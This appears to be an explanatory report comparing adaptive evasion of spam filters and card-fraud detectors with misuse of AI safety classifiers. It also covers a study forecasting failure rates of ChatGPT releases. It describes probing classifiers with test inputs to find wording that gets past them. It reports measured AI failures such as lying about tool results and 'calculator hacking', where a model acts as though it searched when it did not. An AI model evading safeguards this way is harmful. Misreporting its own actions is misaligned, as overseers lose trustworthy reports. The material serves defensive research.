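An advertisement containing the first three words scores 9, or odds of 512 to 1, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 7, still too high. Then adding "attached" lowers it to 6, or 64 to 1, and the filter delivers the message with its offer and link unchanged.

The filter is called naive because it assumes that words appear independently of one another within each kind of mail. "Meeting" therefore counts as much at the bottom of a drug advertisement as in a note from a colleague. The high threshold also helps the spammer, but it is justified because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than seeing an unwanted one.

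### The spammer's cheapest evasion and the filter's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from correct labels and loses from mistakes, and blocking a legitimate message is a loss 10 to 1,000 times as large as missing a spam message. The spammer gains 20 units of utility for each spam message delivered and loses some for every change he makes to a message. In the game, senders of legitimate mail don't change their messages.

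The spammer needs to close the gap between his message's score and the threshold, about 2.4 points in the example. Each change closes part of the gap at some cost, and he looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes all of it. If every added word costs the same, he adds the most legitimate-looking words first. If even the cheapest set costs more than the 20 he would gain, he leaves the message alone. When costs vary, finding the exact answer is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that gets as close to it as desired.

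The new filter works backward from each incoming message. It calculates which blocked spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities toward the chance that the message is spam. If the advertisement arrives with all five words, the filter can calculate that the old filter would have blocked it without "meeting" and "attached", and that adding them was the easiest way to get it through. If the old filter would have classified a message as spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of a disguise suggests that the message is legitimate.

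Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results with the lowest penalty for false positives:

| What the spammer could do | Spam the standard filter missed | Spam the adversary-aware filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

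Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the standard filter. The adversary-aware filter countered added text but only partly countered synonyms. It also blocked no legitimate messages when the spammer could only add text, while the standard filter blocked two. However, the spammer was simulated, and the filter had exact information about his costs and method.

The researchers also had the spammer and the filter take turns repeatedly, with the spammer adding words, and the game never settled. The harmless words he added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as harmless. He then switched to other words, and the earlier ones became useful again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much like the endless retraining that can occur in performative prediction. The adversary-aware filter still did better than the standard one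 in every round.

### How many words and test messages evasion took

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, considered it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter completely, always chooses the best possible attack and doesn't notice when the filter adjusts. To measure what spammers with less knowledge could do, they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

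| How the spammer chose words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Did not work | Did not work | None |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| Short search using the filter's decisions | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Long search using the filter's decisions | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

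The two rows for English words show the best result from four collections of text. Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. A spammer who compared ordinary English with published spam could do fairly well without querying the filter, so keeping the filter secret gave only limited protection.

In ordinary testing, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words to get past it, because it gave some words such large weights that a few of them could outweigh the rest of the message. As in the Kenyan experiment, a developer who compared the two only on unaltered data would have picked the wrong one.

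A long search is more worthwhile for a spammer when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defense. They gave spammers lists of 1,000 good words found with test messages, and the two filters then blocked 63% to 99.9% less spam than before. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the altered messages used for retraining and the spam in the second test drew on the same word lists, so the experiment doesn't show how the filters would handle new lists. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

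Retraining can also harm legitimate senders. If spammers fill their messages with ordinary words, a filter that learns from those messages may start to treat the words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a filter that labelled a larger share of legitimate messages as spam after this kind of "poisoning". One proposed remedy was to ignore common words, since spammers can easily guess them.

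### Which techniques died out in real mail

The experiments used simulated spammers, but techniques also come and go in real spam. Pu and Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) tracked how often messages in a public spam archive matched each of 495 tests from SpamAssassin, a free filter that tests for particular tricks and adds up the results. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), which repeated the study on other mail, reports that Pu and Webb classed 236 tests (48%) as extinct because matches had fallen to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13%) kept matching spam until the end of the study, and the remaining 195 (39%) fit neither group because their matches varied too much or combined several trends.

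Irwin and Friedman also found that about half of the techniques had died out, but the agreement with Pu and Webb may be a coincidence. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Under these, a technique counts as extinct even if it never appeared in the collection.

Neither count shows whether filters caused the extinctions. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) looked for a link by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. One trick that Pu and Webb had studied was to hide formatting code inside words, so that they looked normal to readers but simple filters failed to recognize them. Use of the trick peaked in 2003 and then slowly declined. SpamAssassin added rules against it in June 2004, and Calais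 Guerra and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with filters having made spammers abandon it. But the decline began about six months before SpamAssassin added those rules, so they can't have started it, although other filters may have.

Spammers used illegal characters in subject lines less often after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, but their use then rose above its earlier level and fell only after 2008. A spammer may keep using a trick that one filter detects if it still works on other filters, or if the rest of the message scores low enough to get through.

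For five of the six versions, the newly added rules matched fewer features of spam after release than before. The exception was the latest version, which spammers had had little time to respond to. Calais Guerra and colleagues take the decline as a sign that spammers noticed and changed tactics. That is plausible, but developers write rules to fit spam they have already seen, so the rules would match later spam less well even if it changed for unrelated reasons.

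Spammers also kept using old techniques. In 2010, the 2009 version was the best match for about 60% of spam, but the 2007 version was still the best match for more than 15%. Some spammers were probably using old mailing software or didn't know about newer methods. Filters that dropped old rules too quickly would have missed some of this spam.

A filter rule could keep working after it was published. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a public rule that recognized the markers some spam used to separate the parts of a message. In a large collection of mail from January 2004 to May 2005, the rule matched 17% of the spam and no legitimate mail. The article uses it to show that a very successful rule can last a long time, so it isn't typical. Spammers may not have noticed the markers, which their software added automatically.

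### Changes that had nothing to do with filters

Spam also changes when spammers start selling something else. Fawcett (2003) argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers should study filtering as it happens in a working mailbox, where messages arrive over time and several kinds of change overlap. In April 2003, for example, spammers began to advertise playing cards showing the most wanted people in Iraq. The campaign soon faded, and its words stopped being useful for detecting spam. "Nigeria" became a strong sign of spam only after a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of the country.

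Fawcett treats the arms race with filters as a separate cause of change. When filters began checking for suspicious words, spammers broke those words up with punctuation or hidden code. Some filters then removed this clutter before analyzing the message and also counted it as evidence of spam.

The share of mail that is spam can also change. Fawcett reports that over a month, spam made up between 32% and 90% of one user's daily mail. In the worked example, that difference would move the first term of the score by more than 4 points. This is a larger effect than that of the two harmless words, and it would happen without anyone trying to evade the filter.

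Adversarial drift is the part of the change that comes from people trying to evade the deployed detector. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give it three distinguishing marks:

- Only the malicious inputs change.
- The change depends on which detector is in use, because attackers learn how it behaves before they try to evade it.
- The change matters only if it makes the deployed detector perform worse.

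Broken-up words meet all three conditions. Advertisements for playing cards changed only spam and may have gotten some messages through, but spammers would have sent them whatever filter was in use. A developer can retrain the filter on new advertisements, and this should work until the next campaign, but retraining it against broken-up words gives spammers a reason to find another disguise.

Legitimate mail changes too. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) tested a filter on one person's recent mail after training it on progressively older messages. With the newest training data, the filter had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of rating a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. The chance rose to 1 in 500 with training data about six months old, but fell to 1 in 1,000 with data a month older still.

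Errors rose even faster when only the spam or only the legitimate mail was old. The filter used dates and other signs of their age to tell old messages from new ones, as can happen with malware detectors. A developer who adds this month's jailbreaks to a safety classifier's training data but keeps last year's harmless requests risks the same mistake.

### Why email stayed usable

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. Kumaran (2022), a Gmail product manager, gave the same percentage four years ago, so adaptation hasn't visibly lowered it. At those rates, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still get through, or 14 million a day. Google also can't count spam that neither its systems nor its users recognize.

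Better analysis of words alone can't explain this success, because wording is the easiest part of a message for a spammer to change. Providers also track the domains and network addresses that mail comes from, and treat mail from those with a bad history more strictly. Replacing a network of sending computers is harder than rewording an advertisement. But judging senders too broadly can block a lot of legitimate mail. In 2002, after a surge of spam from poorly protected computers in Korea and China, some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

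A sender's reputation is useful only if others can't easily impersonate the sender. Authentication helps by letting a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail and add a digital signature to each message. A spammer who pretends to write from a bank's domain will then fail the check. *Gmail Quietly Tweaks Anti-Spam Heuristics*, by the email software company Mailbird, reports that in November 2025 Google began to reject mail that broke its sender rules. Before then, Google had mostly sent such mail to spam folders or added warnings.

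Reports from users let providers block a spam campaign while it is still under way. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a message, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and the provider blocks the message after ten reports. If people report it promptly, about 10,000 copies will have arrived by then, and the provider can stop the other 99%. Reports also put pressure on legitimate companies that send too much email. According to Leave Me Alone, which sells email tools, Google recommends that senders keep complaints below 0.1% of messages and avoid reaching 0.3%.

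Frequent filter updates shorten the time a disguise works. SpamAssassin's developers removed 347 of its 655 rules and added 283 new ones between October 2002 and July 2003. Many statistical filters can learn from each newly labeled message without a new version.

All these measures make spam less profitable, so a filter can be useful without being perfect. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 buys a $50 product. A spammer who reaches 50 million people will make 500 sales, worth $25,000. If the filter blocks 99.9% of his messages, his expected revenue falls to $25, which may not cover the cost of sending them. To make up the loss, he would have to send 1,000 times as many messages, which would also attract more reports.

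These measures made spamming less rewarding but didn't stop it. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) examined predictions that spam was dying out, based on its falling volume, and described it as a persistent problem. Twelve years later, the volume Google reports is still enormous.

### What carries over to language models

Like the harmless words in the naive Bayes example, a professional reason becomes weaker evidence that a request is harmless once many people have learned to give one. A safety classifier will then let more harmful requests through if it keeps giving the reason the same weight, and will block more real pharmacists if it gives it less weight.

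Sethi and Kantardzic describe an extreme case in which attackers imitate legitimate inputs so well that no retraining on the same features can separate the two. An email provider can then use what it knows about the sender instead. If a pharmacist and an impostor send a chatbot identical requests, the developer needs evidence from outside the text, such as an account's history or proof of the user's profession. But many people use chatbots through new or anonymous accounts, and a user with a harmful aim can behave well until they make the harmful request.

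Test messages are also useful to chatbot users, because refusals give them the same kind of feedback that spammers got from filters. Randomness in a model's answers offers little protection, because an attacker can overcome inconsistent decisions by sending more tests, as Lowd and Meek note. Some spammers kept using old tricks for years, so developers should keep old jailbreaks in their tests even after most people have stopped using them.

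Blocking most attempts is much less effective for language models than for spam, because a spammer has to reach a mass audience, while a model user may need only one answer. Suppose a filter blocks each harmful attempt independently with 99.9% probability. A spammer who sent 700 messages would expect fewer than one to arrive, and would almost certainly make no sales. Someone who made 700 attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model would have about an even chance of getting it. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter more for a model than the average block rate suggests.

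User reports are also much less useful for catching harmful answers than for catching spam. People who receive spam have a reason to complain, but a user who wanted a harmful answer and got it has good reason to keep quiet. The developer must find these failures itself, and may get labels for them late or never. When the harm falls on someone else, as with Grok's images of real people, the victim may report it, but only after the model has produced the image and someone has shared it.

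With AI models, letting a harmful request through can also be worse than blocking a harmless one, which is the reverse of spam filtering. A missed spam message is a small annoyance, so email providers can set high thresholds for blocking and let doubtful messages through. When a request could lead to serious harm, a developer may prefer to block it if in doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1.

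Harmless users also reword blocked requests, so the first mark of adversarial drift doesn't hold for language models. A pharmacist and a person pretending to be one may learn exactly the same phrasing. Legitimate companies had to adapt to email providers' rules too, but they could authenticate their mail and reduce complaints without imitating spammers.

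## What does payment fraud show about adaptation and late feedback?

A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder complains weeks later, and by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods. Feedback on spam filters is faster because recipients can see at once when a filter has missed something. National statistics on card fraud also let researchers check where fraud went after a new safeguard blocked one route.

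*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reports that criminals try other strategies whenever they learn that a detection method is in place. But new criminals who don't know what banks can already detect keep arriving, so banks need to run their old detectors alongside the new ones. Newcomers may also help explain why some spam tricks lasted for years after filters could catch them.

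One of Bolton and Hand's examples is a 1970 US law that required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Money launderers responded to the rule by splitting larger sums into smaller deposits at different banks, which makes this a clear case of adversarial drift. One deposit just below the limit isn't suspicious but a series of them is, so checking each deposit separately misses the pattern.

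### Few checks and late complaints

A bank can wait weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, but researchers often test fraud detectors as if it learned the truth about every payment by the next day. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how banks get this information in practice. Fixed rules block payments that look clearly fraudulent. The bank authorizes the rest, and a detector scores them for risk. Investigators then call the holders of the riskiest cards and label all the recent payments on those cards as genuine or fraudulent. The bank can label any other payment as fraud if the cardholder disputes it, and counts it as genuine if nobody has complained after about a month.

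Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, from two periods between September 2013 and May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. In the longer period, cardholders made about 185,000 payments a day, of which about 440 were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

Investigators can easily waste those checks, because even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about nine in 100 alerts will be correct.

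The payments also change over time. For instance, customers spend differently during holidays, and fraudsters find new methods. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did not measure these effects separately, so their results can't show how much of the change came from people evading the detector.

### What fresh labels are worth

Investigators' labels are recent, but they are few and cover only cards that the detector had already scored as risky. Labels based on complaints, or the lack of them, cover nearly all payments but arrive late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each kind of label, averaged the two risk scores, and compared the result with a single model trained on both kinds together. In the main test, they assumed the late labels took a week to arrive.

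| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked, 2013 | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked, 2014–2015 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and late labels, in separate models | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every payment from the past week, labeled at once | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and late labels, mixed | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
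| Late labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

The last column gives the chance that the detector rates a random fraudulent payment as riskier than a random genuine one. Keeping the few recent labels separate from the millions of older ones raised the number of fraudulent cards found in 2014–2015 from 25 to 37 per 100 checked. When the researchers mixed the two groups, the recent labels had little influence.

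A fraud detector trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking all payments but among the best at choosing which cards to check. It even chose cards better than a detector given immediate labels for every payment, which no bank could obtain. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute this to the investigators' labels coming from risky cases, which are the ones the detector has to choose among. However, the first detector learned from 15 days of labels and the second from only seven, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

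In a second test, the late labels arrived after 15 days. A detector retrained every day on these labels found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in 2014–2015, barely more than the 23 found by one that was never retrained. With immediate labels, the retrained detector found 31. (According to one passage in the paper, the detector without retraining did better, but the reported averages show the opposite.) Frequent retraining may achieve little if the labels are old.

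The benefit of fresh labels is probably somewhat exaggerated here. A bank blocks a card once it detects fraud, but the researchers left later payments from such cards in the data. A detector with fresh labels could therefore recognize more fraud on the same card, even though the researchers had removed the card numbers. But real delays of about a month would do more damage than the delays they tested.

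### Payments that never get a label

If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a fixed rule blocks 80 payments, 60 fraudulent and 20 genuine. Of the 40 frauds that go through, cardholders report 30 and overlook ten. The bank then trains its detector on the 9,920 payments that went through, with 30 labeled as fraud and 9,890, including the ten overlooked frauds, labeled as genuine. Like the jailbreak detector that retrained on its own labels, this detector learns to treat some missed cases as harmless.

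The detector also learns nothing from the 60 frauds that the rule blocked. If the bank sees no recent fraud of that kind and drops the rule, the detector may let all such fraud through. The bank can't tell that a quarter of the payments it blocked were genuine. Some of these customers may call to complain, but others will just use a different card.

The bank could find out by letting through a random tenth of the payments that the rule would block. In the example, that means eight payments a day, about six of them fraudulent. After 100 days, the bank would have 800 labels and could estimate the genuine share to within about three percentage points, but it would have let through about 600 frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out a similar conflict for investigators, who would ignore a request to check a payment if the only reason was that its label would be informative, because a riskier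 payment would then go unchecked.

They also tried a statistical correction for the fact that investigators label only risky cards. It gave more weight to labeled payments that the system had been unlikely to select, so that the training data would better resemble ordinary payments. With the correction, the detector trained on investigators' labels found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in 2014–2015, compared with 32 without it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this happened because the correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent, although the corrected detector also used a different type of decision tree.

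An AI developer could not reasonably answer one in ten requests for dangerous instructions to see what people did with them. It can at least read the requests its model refused, which often reveal more about a person's purpose than a card payment does. But if the model refuses a question about overdoses, the text may not show whether the user was a pharmacist, and the developer will probably never find out.

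### Where fraud went after chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe can be copied, but a chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copy nearly useless. The chip doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only gives the card's details. So when banks introduced chips, fraudsters could switch to these purchases or use copied stripes in countries without chips.

The United Kingdom introduced chips together with PINs. In the first half of 2005, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £66.1 million to £45.6 million, while losses from remote fraud rose 29% to £90.6 million, according to Fraud Intelligence's *UK card not present fraud rises sharply*. Each changed by about £20 million, but losses from identity theft and from lost, stolen or intercepted cards also fell, by about £33 million. Most of the fraud that disappeared from these categories therefore did not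 reappear as remote fraud.

Some card fraud moved abroad. Finextra's *Jump in card fraud abroad drives up UK losses* quotes the UK payments association, APACS, as saying in 2007 that chip and PIN had driven fraudsters to countries where copied magnetic stripes still worked. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that fraud abroad on UK cards nearly doubled in the two years to 2008.

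The United States switched later, from 2015. The share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to a Federal Reserve study by Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. The same study gives these figures for fraud on credit and debit cards:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit-card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
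| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote fraud per $100 of remote spending | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents |

These figures include only payments that went through. If banks were blocking more remote fraud in 2016, attempts may have risen even faster than losses.

### How much was growth in online shopping?

Remote fraud would have grown even if no fraudster had changed methods, because people were buying more online. Judging from the US figures, remote spending grew by about 11% in 2016. At the 2015 fraud rate, this would have added about $0.37 billion to remote fraud. The actual rise was $1.17 billion, so roughly a third came from increased spending and the rest from a higher fraud rate.

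Chips didn't necessarily cause that higher rate. Hayashi's *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, shows that the rate for debit cards on large networks such as Visa and Mastercard was already rising before the switch. It rose from 14.3 cents per $100 of remote spending in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, then by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Gerdes and colleagues report a faster rise for debit cards, 3.1 cents in 2016 alone, but they used a different survey and warn against drawing strong conclusions from two years of data.

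Over a longer period, growth in remote shopping mattered more. Remote debit spending on the large US networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, while the fraud rate rose only gradually. In the United Kingdom, remote fraud losses rose 243% from 2001 to 2008, but MPA reports that the value of online shopping rose 524%. Remote fraud per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45%. This probably overstates the improvement, because the losses include phone and mail orders but the spending doesn't, and spending on those orders may have grown more slowly.

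Fraudsters in the United States may also have had little reason to switch from counterfeiting cards. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that counterfeiting on the large debit networks cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person debit spending used chips, but shops could still accept the magnetic stripe when a chip failed. In Australia and France, counterfeiting cost only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. So when fraudsters don't switch methods, it can be because the old method still works.

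The remote fraud rate also rose at first in other countries with data, then fell in the United Kingdom and France, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. Hayashi credits improvements in France and Australia to measures such as stronger identity checks and real-time monitoring of payments. Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) reports that by 2023, remote fraud cost 19.2 cents per $100 in Australia and 10.3 cents in the European Economic Area, both less than on US debit networks. Displacement can be temporary if banks also protect the route that fraudsters move to.

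### What an AI developer can't count

Banks eventually hear about much of the fraud they miss, because cardholders who want their money back can ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. British banks also learned of fraud that had moved abroad, since it still involved their cards. The developer of a hosted AI model receives every request in full but rarely learns what people do with the answers. Someone cheated by a model-written message may not know a model was involved, and has no process like a chargeback that would alert the developer.

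This makes a fall in detected misuse hard to interpret. Suppose a developer detects 800 harmful requests one month and 400 the next. With invented numbers, at least three explanations fit:

| | Harmful requests received | Share detected | Detected | Missed | Sent to other models instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Second month, if users gave up | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 0 |
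| Second month, if users evaded detection | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Second month, if users moved elsewhere | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The number of harmful requests that the detector missed may have halved or tripled. People may find missed evasion if they review a random sample of all traffic, but the sample would have to be very large because harmful requests are rare.

A developer could count every harmful request it received and still not know whether users had given up or moved elsewhere. Developers would need to combine their figures, as APACS did for British card fraud. The combined figures would still omit anyone who had switched to a model with public weights running on a private computer, because no company receives those requests.

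Money laundering may be a closer comparison than card fraud. Bolton and Hand note that investigators can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and that even then they miss some. Launderers adapt so readily that the authorities may catch only the incompetent ones. An AI developer that trains its detector on banned accounts faces the same risk, since those accounts may belong to the users who were worst at hiding what they were doing.

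Following people across accounts can recover some of the missing information. According to Bolton and Hand, phone companies found that disconnected fraudsters often called the same numbers from new accounts. A developer could similarly check whether a banned user's project reappears under another account. A reappearance would show that the ban hadn't deterred that user. If the project doesn't reappear, the user may have given up, disguised it or taken it to another model.

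## How much do changed user inputs distort pre-release forecasts?

In the one release for which OpenAI measured the effect separately, changed user inputs distorted its forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT use by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from flaws in the simulation that produced the forecasts. To get these results, Williams and colleagues had new models continue real conversations, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. This is the most direct evidence on how much changed inputs can distort a forecast, but it comes from everyday chat, where most people have no safeguard to get around.

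### From old conversations to a forecast

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. To forecast each new model's failure rates, Williams and colleagues sampled an earlier model's conversations at random and had the new model write one reply in each. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each reply for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations to get the actual failure rates.

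The researchers used conversations from GPT-5, the first of the four releases, but made no forecast for it. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### Which failures will become more common?

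Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that caused earlier models to fail. OpenAI uses this set for release decisions, and it covers nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. When the actual rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. The simulation therefore did better only on the larger changes. These matter most for a release decision, but 13 cases is a small sample.

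The old-failure set may have done badly because users' inputs had changed, but there are other explanations. Three of its six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the set's extremism prompts, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the old-failure set scores seven out of ten.

OpenAI's choice of prompts also matters. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model's score shows whether those problems remain, but the model may have improved on those cases while failing more often on others. GPT-5.4 failed none of the set's prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing. From this, Williams and colleagues estimated that it would give 0.7 bad replies of that kind per 100,000 in use. The actual rate was 11.4, and the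 simulation's forecast was 12.0.

Faulty scoring can mislead too. On the prompts about hate, GPT-5.5's safety score was 0.868, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, even though its policies allow such translations. To find out how much the set's age matters, OpenAI would have to compare it with a set of newer conversations chosen and scored in the same way.

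### Doing no better than assuming no change

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The median error is also similar for both methods, with forecasts too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

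The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast. If a failure occurs in K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The penalty is larger when the forecast makes the observed count less likely. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates behind it, per 100,000 replies:

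| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

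The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast missed. But the simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would make up facts. The scoring rule gives more weight to errors on common failures, and without made-up facts it would have scored better than the no-change forecast. The result also depended on late corrections. The forecasts registered in April were slightly ahead until the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Neither method has a clear lead on these data.

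However, the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with only three of the nine that changed less. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was often a good guess. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will stay the same, and the no-change forecast can never predict a rise.

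The simulation's forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content and too high for two, so most of its errors were in the less safe direction.

### Separating changed inputs from imperfect simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, calls changes in input a major concern, especially if users adapt to what a new model can do. To measure this effect, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own users' conversations, using the same simulation as before. This allowed them to divide each error into two parts:

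forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

Apart from the actual rate, both rates on the right-hand side come from simulations with GPT-5.4. The first fraction shows the effect of changed inputs, because its two rates use the same model and simulation but different conversations. The second fraction compares simulated with real use, using conversations from the same release.

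Suppose the forecast for a failure is 25 per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 20, and the actual rate is 30. Changed inputs make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.25, and imperfect simulation makes it too low by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.2. A forecast can therefore be close to the actual rate despite two larger errors, and fixing only one of them can make it worse.

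The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of that error came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any of the 20 failures would have been about 2.5-fold.

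An error of that size still matters if a developer's decision depends on the exact rate. If a company would delay a release at 50 bad replies per 100,000, a forecast of 30 could lead it to release a model with an actual rate of 75. But the error is much smaller than the change in the jailbreak detector's miss rate, which rose from 0.2% to 5.5% during 2023. The miss rate covered only jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI's forecasts average over everything people ask.

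User adaptation is only one possible cause of the 2.5-fold error. The older conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, which included the holidays, and the newer ones came from two weeks in March. People may have joined, left or changed what they used ChatGPT for. The conversations also contain earlier model replies, which differ between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and can influence what the model writes next. Some of these effects may have canceled each other out, so user adaptation could have had a larger effect than the total suggests.

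Users also had little time to adapt to GPT-5.4 before its actual rates were measured, one to three weeks after release. The jailbreaks of 2023 took an average of 23 days to reach prompt-sharing websites. A workaround that spread that slowly would barely have shown up in the March data.

### Changes within a single release

Failure rates also varied while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier releases and found that the median category's rate varied more within a release than from one release to the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the difference between releases was greater than the variation within a release. A developer that tests a model only once, at launch, will miss the variation within a release.

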